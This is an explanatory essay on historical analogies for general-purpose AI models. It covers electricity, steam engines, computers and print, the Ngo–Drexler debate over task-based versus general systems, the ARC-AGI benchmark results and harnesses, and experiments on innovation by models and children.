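# Historical analogies for early general-purpose AI: what past technologies and biological evolution suggest, and how far the comparisons hold

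## What is being compared when AI is likened to an earlier technology?

People have compared artificial intelligence (AI) with steam engines, electricity, computers, the printing press, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, the human brain and the evolution that produced it. They do so because nobody yet knows how AI will turn out, and a past case whose outcome is known gives them something to reason from. In any analogy, the familiar case is the source and the new case is the target. The target here is the general-purpose AI model, a kind of computer program that most people first encountered in the 2020s. A good deal of the confusion in these comparisons comes from a vague idea of what that program is.

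### How a general-purpose model is made and used

An early general-purpose AI model is a single trained model that people can use for many tasks it wasn't specifically built to do. GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI released in 2020, is an early example, and its successors up to 2026 also count.

Developers make such a model in two stages. The first is pretraining. They take a neural network, which is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers inside it, and run an enormous quantity of text and computer code through it, often with images and sound as well. At each step the network predicts what comes next in a passage. The training procedure compares the prediction with the real continuation and shifts the numbers a little, so that the same error becomes less likely. Nobody has to label the data, because the next word is already there to serve as the answer. A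 network that predicts well across recipes, court judgments and Python programs has to pick up a fair amount about cooking, law and programming along the way. It also needs far more language than a person does: by the account in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024), orders of magnitude more than a child hears before becoming fluent. ("LLM" stands for "large language model", the commonest type of general-purpose model.)

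After pretraining, a model only continues text. If a user types a question, it may well continue with more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers make it more useful by training it further to follow instructions, using written examples of good answers, people's judgments about which of two answers is better, and mathematics and programming problems that a computer can mark.

Using a language model takes no new code. *The universal translator* (Yates, 2026) calls the chat window "a clever trick". Each time the user sends a message, the software feeds the model the entire conversation, the developer's standing instructions and the output of any tools called, and the model produces its "reply" by continuing that transcript. Yates has come to think of the model less as autocomplete than as a translator, since it turns an English description into working code. Unlike users of older machines,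 its users can change the task mostly by changing their wording. A mill owner who wanted an engine to do a new job had to buy or build machinery, whereas someone who has just had a model draft a letter can have it summarise a contract by asking.

The stage of development matters too. A steam engine pumping water out of an English coal mine in the 1720s was slow, burned a lot of coal and could not move, so a visitor who saw it would have had little reason to predict the locomotive. First versions can be poor guides to what a technology becomes, and both the faults and the merits of today's AI models may turn out to be limited to these first versions. Many comparisons also match a mature technology with an early one. Someone who likens AI to electricity is probably comparing this year's AI models with electricity as it comes from a wall socket, after a century of development.

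### Three meanings of "general"

Electricity is general in two senses. Nearly every industry uses it, and all the uses rely on one mechanism, since the same current drives a loom, a lamp and a telephone exchange. AI is similar in both respects. Firms in unrelated trades use it, and a tutoring service and a programming tool may run on the same trained model.

"General" can also mean able to handle unfamiliar tasks, as when people call a person generally capable. A competent clerk can usually work out how to fill in a form they haven't seen before. Electricity has no such ability. It can power a washing machine, but an engineer has to design the machine first. An argument from electricity to AI can therefore carry over breadth of use and a shared mechanism, but it can't show whether a machine can handle unfamiliar tasks.

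Anthony Bucci, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, contrasts the calculator, which has a well-defined set of uses, with the chatbot, whose uses are open-ended and unspecified. But the range of things users may ask for doesn't show how well a model copes with requests unlike anything in its training. That is harder to establish than it looks, because the training data are so broad that researchers have trouble finding such requests.

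*LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* recounts that Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or beat typical human performance on most of the analogy problems they set it. Stevenson and three co-authors (2024) then tested whether this skill would transfer to other alphabets. They gave children, adults and language models problems such as "a b is to a c as j k is to what?" (the answer is j l, since the last letter moves on by one), first in the Latin alphabet, then in the Greek alphabet, and finally in an ordered list of arbitrary symbols. Unlike the models, children and adults easily applied the rule to the Greek letters and the symbols.

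These results are compatible, because a model can do well on a familiar form of puzzle and still do poorly when the symbols change, and a test that never changes the symbols will not detect this. Both results show how to tell breadth of training from ability on new tasks, but they describe models that are at least two years old and so don't establish a limit for the models of 2026.

Ted Underwood, a scholar who studies literature with computational methods, draws a wider lesson from the same distinction. He argues that the rapid progress of the past decade came from training on vast and diverse collections of text and images, rather than from finding a core of intelligence that made every particular skill possible. If he is right, a model's range reflects the range of its training material, and "general" in AI is closer to "widely trained" than to "able to do anything". The opposing view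 is that enough varied training produces methods that work beyond the training material. Both sides can cite the same long list of tasks that models perform, so the length of the list does little to settle the disagreement.

### What economists mean by a general-purpose technology

Economists have a term that sounds as if it should help here. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General-Purpose Technologies*, argued that a handful of technologies drive whole eras of growth, and named the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors as examples. They gave such technologies three defining features:

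- Pervasiveness. The technology spreads to most sectors of the economy, in the plain restatement that Jovanovic and Rousseau give.
- Improvement. It keeps getting better, and so keeps lowering costs for its users.
- Innovational complementarities. An advance in the technology makes it more rewarding for the industries that use it to invent things of their own, and those inventions in turn make a further advance in the technology more valuable. Small electric motors made power tools worth inventing, and power tools gave motor makers a reason to build smaller motors.

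Economists shorten "general-purpose technology" to "GPT", which in the names of OpenAI's models stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) warns readers about this clash in *AI and the Economy*. It can be confusing because the sentence "GPTs are GPTs" looks like a tautology, but it claims that generative pre-trained transformers are general-purpose technologies.

AI meets the improvement test most easily. Makrehchi (2025) observes in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that scaling laws (regularities linking a model's performance to the data and computing power used to train it) were still predicting results reasonably well, and that the cost of running models was still falling. The evidence for pervasiveness is more mixed. Zeytoon-Nejad expects AI to reach virtually every sector because every sector involves some analytical work. That argument concerns where AI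 could be useful, whereas Makrehchi found most of the economic value so far in a few familiar areas, including programming, customer support and education.

The evidence for innovational complementarities is the weakest, as expected this early. Makrehchi lists new kinds of business that have grown up around the models, such as firms that test them for safety. But Zeytoon-Nejad points out that the largest gains from electricity came from higher productivity in the industries that used it, and it is still a forecast that AI can follow the same path. AI is a strong candidate for a general-purpose technology, though its record, unlike steam's, is not yet complete.

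The definition of a general-purpose technology does not require it to handle unfamiliar tasks. Semiconductors qualify, though they do only what their designers and programmers arrange for them to do. An economist who classes AI with semiconductors is therefore making a claim about how widely AI is likely to spread through the economy, not about whether one model can do the work of many specialised ones.

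### The form of an analogy

In an argument from analogy, the source has some property X and the target resembles the source, so the target probably has X too. The argument supports that conclusion only if the resemblance has something to do with X.

An analogy can suggest a hypothesis about AI, but the hypothesis still has to be tested. For example, people learn better from a curriculum that puts easy material before hard. Training a neural network resembles human learning in some respects, so it is reasonable to guess that a network would also learn better this way. Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) found no convincing demonstration that it does, although choosing better-quality material did seem to help.

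Most people who use an analogy never write it out like this, and often they don't notice that they are using one. One Useful Thing's *Blinded by Analogies* describes newcomers who take a chatbot for a sort of computer or robot, ask it first for facts, often about their own lives, and are dismayed when it confidently makes things up. They had reasoned that computers are accurate and that a chatbot is a computer. A chatbot does run on a computer, but that doesn't make it accurate. A database is accurate because it returns what somebody stored in it, whereas a language model composes a likely continuation of the text.

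### From one slogan to thirteen stories

The best-known comparison is Andrew Ng's slogan that AI is the new electricity. Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, used it in a talk at Stanford on 25 January 2017, according to Synced's *Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity* (2017). insideHPC's *Andrew Ng on why Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity* (2017) quotes him as saying that electricity had transformed agriculture, transportation, communication and manufacturing, and that AI now had a clear path to doing the same for many industries.

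The slogan "AI is the new electricity" described an earlier kind of AI. Stanford's *Andrew Ng* (2017) illustrated AI with directions from Siri, recommendations from Netflix and fraud alerts from a bank. A report of another of Ng's talks, Coursera's *AI is the New Electricity for Business & Society*, attributed all of AI's economic value at the time to supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples to turn an input into a simple response. For example, given an advertisement and some facts about a user, a system estimates whether the user will click. Each such system did one job. AI in 2017 was therefore general in roughly the way that electricity is, as one method that engineers fitted separately to each use, so the comparison was close. People now apply the slogan to models that do many jobs without separate fitting, and that part of the comparison needs a new argument.

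Five years later the blogger dynomight (2022), in *Historical analogies for large language models*, took the opposite approach and offered thirteen analogies at once: ice, chess, tractors, railroads, swords, sword fighting, mass production, prefabricated homes, photography, Segways, scissor doors (car doors that swing upwards), pornography and calculators. Because nobody knows how language models will change the world, dynomight suggests asking what would happen if they followed each of these histories, and focuses on writing to keep the exercise concrete. In the Segway version, the models work well enough but are not worth the trouble for most purposes, and life goes on much as before. That scenario now looks less plausible. Nielsen, in *How Big Is AI?*, cites expected global AI spending of $2.5 trillion in 2026, far more than people ever spent on Segways, although spending does not prove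 that the buyers got their money's worth.

Tractors and photography make the more interesting pair, because both are success stories but they lead to opposite forecasts for writers. Before tractors, most people had to farm; afterwards, one person could tend a field that had needed thirty. *The farming analogy for AI doesn't hold up* (Solmaz, 2026) describes how people apply this argument to software developers. It extends easily to writers, implying that one writer with a model will produce as much copy as thirty did and the other twenty-nine will find different work. Solmaz objects that land is limited while software can expand without end, so cheaper production may lead to far more software rather than fewer developers. The objection is weaker for writers because prose needs readers, whose time is limited.

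The comparison with photography leads to a gentler forecast. Oppenheimer, in *The Prompt Engineer Is the Artist of Our Age*, recalls that the painter Paul Delaroche reportedly declared painting dead on seeing an early photograph in 1839. Painters responded by leaving exact likeness to the camera and moving towards abstraction and surrealism. By this reasoning, writers will leave routine prose to the models and do stranger and better work. The blogger ayjay, in *comparisons are odorous*, objects that defenders of this story leave out how photography largely replaced certain kinds of art and changed the place of drawing and painting in the culture. Painters of portrait miniatures, for example, gained little from the survival of painting as a whole.

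The two forecasts differ on whether readers care who wrote a text. Flour from a mechanised farm makes the same bread, so buyers had no reason to care who had ploughed the field. A photograph is a different object from a painting, and some buyers still wanted paintings. The tractor is the better guide if readers care only about the text itself, and photography is better if they also care who wrote it. Readers probably care who wrote a memoir but not who wrote a car manual, so each analogy may fit some kinds of text. Testing this requires evidence about readers, which the analogies can't provide.

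### Where the comparisons disagree

Some comparisons that seem to conflict address different questions. Makrehchi uses nuclear technology to think about catastrophic risk, the Industrial Revolution to think about work and growth, and the series of inventions from the personal computer to the mobile phone to think about who gets access. Makrehchi holds that all three comparisons can apply together. Nielsen likewise uses the internet to explain early adoption and human history to explain the next thirty years. The sources do disagree on three matters.

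One thing being compared is the pace of improvement. The history of engines suggests steady gains over a very long time. Some people who reason from human evolution expect a leap, because humans pulled far ahead of other apes in a short time by evolutionary standards.

Another is the pace of diffusion, or how quickly a technology spreads into use, which can differ sharply from how quickly it improves. *Horses*, an essay quoted on the conference site Conffab, gives an example. By its figures, engines improved by about 20% a decade for two centuries, and horses were unaffected for the first 120 years, but 90% of the horses in the United States then disappeared between 1930 and 1950. The series starts with steam engines, whereas petrol and diesel vehicles displaced the horse. Even so, someone who knew the exact rate of improvement could have been badly wrong about when the effects would arrive.

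The remaining disagreement is over whether AI will need to be specialised for each use. Steam, electricity and computers reached most of their users through equipment or programs designed for particular jobs. If AI does the same, much of its value will come from versions adapted to single trades, and the firms that adapt them will matter about as much as the firms that train the models. The comparison with the human brain suggests less need for specialised versions, since the same person can learn both accountancy and carpentry. Users of general-purpose models can already switch tasks by changing their instructions, so anyone who expects AI to be specialised as steam engines were has to explain what adaptation would still be needed.

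## Must a general model be fitted to each task, as steam, electricity and computers were?

Fitting a technology to a new use can mean designing a machine, writing a program or typing a sentence. A distinction drawn in 2020 by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, helps to separate these cases. In what he called the task-based approach, developers optimise an AI system for each of the many tasks it does. In the generalisation-based approach, the system handles a new task with little or no training on it, by reusing what it learned on others.

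Ngo compared the task-based approach to electricity, which needs a separate appliance for each purpose, and to computers, which need a programmer to write detailed instructions for each piece of software. Developers took a similar approach with the best-known game-playing systems of the time. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts and the training procedure reinforces whatever scored well. Each system became expert only at what it had practised, such as Go or StarCraft.

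Ngo's examples of the generalisation-based approach were the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. After pretraining alone, GPT-2 matched or beat the best earlier results on many language tasks. Previous systems had scored well only after training on the particular task and dataset. He also pointed to people, who do adult jobs that neither evolution nor childhood trained them for directly.

Ngo treated the two approaches as parts of a spectrum, since what counts as one task is partly a matter of choice. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, learned by playing against itself and then faced human opponents, who play differently. This could be called a single task, or two tasks with some generalisation between them. Either way the gap is small, and he expected that AI would have to cross much bigger gaps to do many economically important jobs.

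He later explained the reasoning behind this to Daniel Filan in the podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. A system can get by on memorised rules of thumb in a narrow domain, but not if it faces many kinds of situation, has little data, or has to keep a task going for weeks.

### Broad ability from many specialised services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the fullest case for the task-based approach. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that AI could come to do nearly everything without any single system able to do it all. He called the result Comprehensive AI Services. Separate services would translate, recognise images or design aircraft parts, and some would specialise in coordinating the others. In a 2018 talk at the EA Global conference, he explained that "comprehensive" corresponds to "general" in "artificial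 general intelligence" (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.

Even a long list of services falls short of general ability, because somebody will always want something that isn't on it. Drexler answered that AI development itself consists of tasks, such as interpreting a client's request, suggesting a design, testing it and monitoring it in use. Once AI services can do these tasks, they can build a new service for a client with a new task. The general ability then belongs to the whole collection of services, including those that build new ones.

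Drexler had practical reasons to expect this arrangement. A translation service does not need to include the systems used to develop AI, and a product with a fixed purpose is easier to test before release. He also argued that broad knowledge is compatible with a narrow job, so a model's broad knowledge alone does not contradict his view. A translator works better if it knows some chemistry and history, but it can use that knowledge only for translating.

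Ngo, who had discussed the idea with Drexler several times, called it important in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) but doubted many of its conclusions. His main counterexample, from 2020, was the job of a chief executive, which includes setting strategy, hiring people and writing speeches. Doing any of these well depends on the company's industry, size, culture, competitors and dealings with government. Ngo thought it virtually impossible to simulate all this for training. There are also far too few chief executives to learn from, since reinforcement learning can take billions of steps on much simpler problems. He expected developers to train AI on other tasks with plenty of data and rely on the skills transferring to the executive's job.

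Whether the executive's job can be divided among services, as their defenders could argue, depends on how much each service needs to know about the rest of the job. A hiring service that has to understand the company's strategy, finances and internal quarrels is no longer very narrow. Ngo told Filan that there is also an efficiency argument for a single system, because training it as a whole on one feedback signal shapes its parts to work together.

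Revisiting his report in 2023, Drexler wrote that he had pictured specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas language models provide translation, summaries and computer code from a single general technology. But developers still adapted these models to particular roles with further training and written instructions, and the models' generality made this easier. His expectation of many focused products has held up better than his expectation that they would run on specialised systems.

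### The steam engine began with one job

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. A rocking beam carried the movement to the pump rod. The motion was too uneven to turn machinery directly, and the engine burned so much fuel that it was most practical where coal was cheap. When rivers ran low, some ironworks used it indirectly, to help run the water wheels that worked their furnace bellows.

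The steam pump took about seventy years to become a general source of power. James Watt cut its fuel consumption in the 1760s by condensing the steam in a separate vessel. In 1780 James Pickard patented a crank and flywheel that turned the engine's strokes into steady rotation. The patent kept Watt from using the crank, so he devised a set of gears for the same purpose. His double-acting engine of 1782 smoothed the motion by driving the piston in both directions. By 1788 one of his engines was turning 43 polishing machines in a factory that made buttons and buckles. The same turning shaft could drive a cotton mill if it was connected to the right machinery.

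General-purpose AI models seem to reverse this order, but only if one looks at a single trained model. GPT-3 could draft, translate and answer questions before most of the products that use such models existed, and much of the fitting came afterwards. The transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, followed the older order. Google researchers introduced it in 2017, when most AI products did one job each, as the previous section described, and they built it mainly for translation. It then went from one use to many, as the steam engine did, but in only about three years.

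Many tasks can take the form of text in and text out, so one transformer could serve them all, roughly as rotary motion let one engine drive many kinds of machine. The comparison fails because the engine supplied only motion, and everything specific to spinning cotton was in the spinning machine, whereas a language model also supplies some of the know-how. A law firm may have to give the model instructions and access to files, and have someone check its work, but it doesn't have to teach the model what a contract is. This is a good reason to expect language models to need less fitting to each task than steam engines did, though it doesn't show how much less.

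### From rewiring to programs to operating systems

Early computers are a closer comparison, because they too could change tasks. ENIAC, completed at the University of Pennsylvania in 1945, was built to calculate artillery firing tables, but it could do other calculations if its operators set its switches and replugged its cables, which could take days. The first computer to keep its instructions in memory ran in Manchester in 1948. Computers of this kind needed only a new program, with no rewiring, to take on a new task.

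Someone still had to write the computer's program, step by step. A general-purpose model removes much of that work, but it is less predictable than a correct program, which makes a computer carry out the same steps every time. A model given an instruction in English may do something else, so part of the effort that once went into programming goes into checking the model's work.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, developed the comparison in a 2025 talk, *Software Is Changing (Again)*. He likened language models to three things:

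- Utilities. Laboratories spend heavily to build the supply, charge for it by the amount used, and leave their customers stranded when it fails.
- Chip factories. They take a great deal of capital and rely on closely guarded technical knowledge.
- Operating systems, the software (such as Windows) that manages a computer and runs other programs on it. In this version the model acts as the processor, and the text it can take into account at one time is its working memory.

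Karpathy thought the models were at about the stage computers had reached in the 1960s. Computers were so expensive then that many people shared one, each through a terminal, and today's users likewise share models that run in distant data centres. He thought typing into a chat window was like typing commands into a terminal, as people did before computers had windows and icons.

The first two comparisons are about the business of supplying AI. Only the comparison with an operating system addresses whether a model must be fitted to each task. It suggests that fitting is needed, because people buy a computer for its applications. But a language model can write a letter without a separate word processor, which an operating system would need. The analogy therefore probably overstates how many separate applications people will need, though it may hold for applications that connect a model to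 a company's records or keep track of a long job.

### Ngo's forecasts in 2026

Ngo confidently predicted that the task-based approach would produce superhuman self-driving cars well before the generalisation-based approach did. That looks right so far. Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries passengers without a driver in several American cities, and its cars rely on years of data and engineering devoted to driving. Its own published comparisons, which cover places where it has chosen to operate, show that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But the boundary between the two approaches has begun to blur, because Waymo's researchers have also built an experimental driving model on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model.

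Ngo also thought that task-based training might automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics, if developers could collect the right data. Developers did collect a lot of data in mathematics and programming, but they used it to train general-purpose models further. The result is a broadly trained model with intensive practice in certain fields, which neither of his labels quite fits.

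The forecast about executives remains open. Ngo expected AI that generalises to be doing such work well before anyone could train an AI for it directly, but neither approach has yet produced an AI that can run a large company. The nearest public trial was much smaller. In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude manage a small shop in the company's office, choosing stock and setting prices. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. Models have improved a good deal since then, so the trial is little guide to what they could do in late 2026. It does show why the forecast is hard to score, since a year of management decisions has no final result as a game does.

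### Specialised models against general ones

If fitting matters as much for AI as it did for steam, a model built for one field should beat a general model in that field. In 2023 Bloomberg built BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, trained on a mixture of financial documents and ordinary text. Within months, researchers ran OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4 on the same kinds of financial tests and found that it beat BloombergGPT on most of them.

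A more recent contest used puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, the second of the ARC Prize Foundation's tests meant to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered the 2025 competition. Nvidia's NVARC team won with a score of 24%, using a small model that it trained on artificial puzzles and kept training during the test. By July 2026, Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

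NVARC and Opus 5 did not compete on equal terms. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes that NVARC won under the competition's limits on resources, and Opus 5 came out months later and did not have to work within them. BloombergGPT's rival had the same kind of advantage. These results therefore can't show that general models beat specialised ones when resources are equal. In practice resources seldom are equal, because the developer of a general model can spread the cost of training over every industry that uses it, while the developer of a specialised model has only one industry to cover that cost.

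It is also unclear how general the winner was. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers had trained their models, deliberately or not, on puzzles like those in its first two tests. Its evidence includes a transcript in which Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' numbering of colours, although its instructions mentioned neither the numbering nor the test's name. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles of a certain kind, check the answers by computer, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. Repeating this millions of times makes a general model partly a specialist in those puzzles.

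### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, was designed to make this kind of preparation harder. It consists of 135 simple games on a grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or what counts as winning. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable objects, and tried to make every game unlike the others. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate solutions. Most of the games are private and deliberately different from the 25 that anyone can play.

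The foundation reports that people can solve all of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them finished it, even if the other eight did not. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

The score measures how few moves a player needs. For each level that an AI completes, the scorers divide a human benchmark number of moves by the AI's number and square the result:

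level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

An AI that needs twice as many moves as the benchmark gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more, and the testers stop a run once it has used five times as many moves as a typical human. So a score of 50% doesn't mean an AI won half the games.

The best score when ARC-AGI-3 was released was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to an April revision of the foundation's paper. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported different launch figures, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leading at 0.37%. The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%, and Opus 5 30.2% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6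 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, and 99.9% in a second kind of run.

The two results for Astra differ because they came from different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information, stores what it has done and carries out its moves. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the material a model can draw on at each step. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses a long history instead of cutting it off. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

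OpenAI had already shown in July that switching on the two features raised Sol's score on the easier public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. In the official set-up, the model lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game afresh. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so it is reasonable to let a model do the same.

Some harnesses, though, contain part of the solution. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but the model still scored 0% on another. This is fitting to a task in the old sense, as when an engineer builds a machine for one trade. Chollet made much the same distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, rejecting harnesses made for the test and accepting general settings that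 any customer can use. By that standard Astra's 99.9% is legitimate, but the model and its memory system achieved it together.

Astra also learned quickly, as measured by moves. In a run with OpenAI's features, it used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels. It recorded positions, rules and plans in a compact notation of its own. But the score doesn't include the computation between moves. The run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 private games in that set, while the human testers received roughly $13 per game before bonuses.

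These results are hard to reconcile with the view that a model can do only what its developers fitted it to do. Scores were near zero for the first months after release, and a full year of such scores would have supported that view. ARC Prize regards Astra as meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that it is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite endings, which most real-world situations lack.

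### When training is itself a kind of fitting

A sceptic can accept all these scores and still defend the task-based approach. Developers now train their models by reinforcement learning on tasks they have chosen, which may amount to fitting the models to those tasks. A model trained on enough kinds of task will look general to almost everyone who uses it. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* made a version of this argument before Astra appeared. It held that reasoning models, which write out a chain of working before they answer, do well where they already have broad knowledge of a field and where a computer can check their answers exactly. On this account, they still depend on training for particular tasks, but they now learn ways of reasoning about those tasks rather than the answers.

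The clearest evidence for the sceptic comes from Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder reports that its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game built from common elements before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern is consistent with training on games of that type, though his test can't show what Anthropic used.

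Astra's results outside the games were also uneven. TNW reported that in Artificial Analysis's tests at launch, Astra improved on long knowledge-work tasks but got worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. A large rise in general ability should have helped with most of these, although a model can also lose skills in training for unrelated reasons.

But practice with puzzle games cannot explain everything. It might teach a model to test each control in turn and watch what changes, but it can't teach the rules of a private game the model has never met, which the model has to find during play. Reinforcement learning on chosen tasks also doesn't by itself make a system task-based in Ngo's sense. He himself suggested producing an AI executive by training a system to follow instructions in a simulated world, then letting it carry its planning and learning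 skills into a real company. The important question is how much the new task differs from anything in the training, and outsiders can rarely tell because developers publish little about the tasks they train on.

The models of 2026 therefore seem to belong somewhere in the middle of Ngo's spectrum. They can learn an unfamiliar game without being fitted to it, but developers may well have fitted them to games in general. The difference matters a great deal for forecasts, though not for many buyers, since a model that has practised everything they need is as good as one that could have worked it out. If the ability comes mainly from training on many tasks, AI will improve fastest where developers pay for training tasks and can mark the answers by computer, and work like an executive's will lag behind. If the ability is more general, models should also improve in fields where nobody has paid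 for such tasks.

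## Are AI models closer to writing and print than to engines?

Nearly everything a model learns in pretraining comes from things that people wrote, drew or filmed for other people, whereas a steam engine has no such input. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans build on this difference in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They see a large model as a way for people to use information that other people have gathered, and argue that it is a mistake to think of it mainly as an intelligent agent that perceives the world, forms goals and acts.

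In their example, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers. Steam and electricity also changed culture, but without carrying or organising information themselves.

### What a model shares with books, prices and government files

Writing and pictures let people learn from someone who was far away or dead. Print multiplied the copies, and internet search made it possible to find the right page among billions. AI models have the same basic use, since someone who asks one how to prune a rose benefits from what gardeners have written. Unlike a search engine, which links to the gardeners' own pages, a model composes new text from patterns in their writing.

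Farrell and colleagues compare this reworking of information to what markets and bureaucracies do. Their account of markets comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that a price sums up more facts than any buyer could collect. A manufacturer who sees the price of tin rise uses less tin, without having to know which mine has closed. The price is "lossy", meaning it leaves out most of the detail, so nobody can work back from it to the mine. An election result condenses millions of opinions in a similar way.

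Bureaucracies also simplify information, by sorting people and property into categories so that officials can deal with millions of cases. The anthropologist James Scott argued that all states have governed this way. An AI model likewise reduces a huge body of text to a form that people can work with, for example to put ornate prose into plain language or shorten a long argument.

These technologies also lead people to neglect whatever the summary leaves out. Farrell and colleagues say that central banks reduced the financial economy to a few variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the 2008 crisis began. An AI model's errors and omissions could mislead its users in the same way.

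### What the comparison predicts

A model trained to reproduce human text should be more accurate in situations that the text often describes than in rare or new ones. It should pass on and reorganise knowledge well but discover little by itself. Farrell and colleagues say that more data and computing power won't turn such models into intelligent agents.

They also expect the effects to depend heavily on institutions. People had to work to establish editors, libel laws and peer review for print, and deposit insurance and securities regulators for markets. Ownership matters too, because a company that distributes information makes more money by paying the people who produce it less. They leave open whether models will make culture more uniform. A system that favours the common case tends to have that effect, but people could also have models with different perspectives argue with one another.

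Comparing AI models to writing doesn't by itself imply that they discover little. Fang, Tao and Li (2025) make the same comparison in *Closer to Language than Steam* and reach almost the opposite conclusion. They argue that AI produces new thoughts, whereas writing only stored human ones. The claim that models discover little needs separate evidence, which Gopnik's group had already looked for in experiments with children.

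### Teapots and blickets

*Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) distinguishes imitation, which applies existing knowledge, from innovation, which goes beyond it. Imitation can include small inferences, such as that a taller ladder will reach a higher shelf than a two-foot ladder does.

In one experiment, the researchers asked which of three objects a person could use to draw a circle without a compass, a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The right answer was the teapot, because it has a round base to trace, though people associate rulers with compasses. For comparison, the researchers also asked which object went best with the compass, to which the right answer was the ruler. They gave such problems to 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models. Because the order of the options could change a model's answer, they gave each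 model every problem in all six orders.

| | Picked the associated object | Picked the object that would work |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Every model did worse at finding a new use than at matching familiar objects, as the group had predicted, while the adults did better. Random guessing would have scored about 33%, so the association seems to have misled OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which scored 8.9%. But GPT-4, released less than four months after text-davinci-003, came within ten points of the children. Yiu and colleagues couldn't tell whether training on images or feedback from human raters explained the improvement.

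The other experiment used a "blicket detector", a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when the right blocks are on it. The rule may require one block or a combination. Four-year-olds who were free to play with it worked out the rule and which blocks were "blickets". The researchers then described the children's trials in words to several models, including ChatGPT and Google's PaLM and LaMDA, but the models failed to find the rule.

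The children had chosen their own trials, whereas the models only read about them. This makes the comparison uneven, but it also illustrates the group's view that some knowledge comes only from acting on the world. Some models cited the group's earlier blicket papers as the source of their answers, so the test was not entirely new to them.

These results are from 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models. When GPT-6 Astra played ARC-AGI-3, it had to discover hidden rules by trying moves, which is much closer to what the four-year-olds did.

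### Erdős problems

Open problems in mathematics are a harder test, because no complete solution exists for a model to pass on. Many of the tests so far use questions posed by Paul Erdős (1913–1996). He left many hundreds, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website.

The first big claim fitted the cultural view almost perfectly, because GPT-5 had done what a very good librarian does. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president announced that the model had solved ten Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it had actually found published solutions that Bloom hadn't known about, and Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation".

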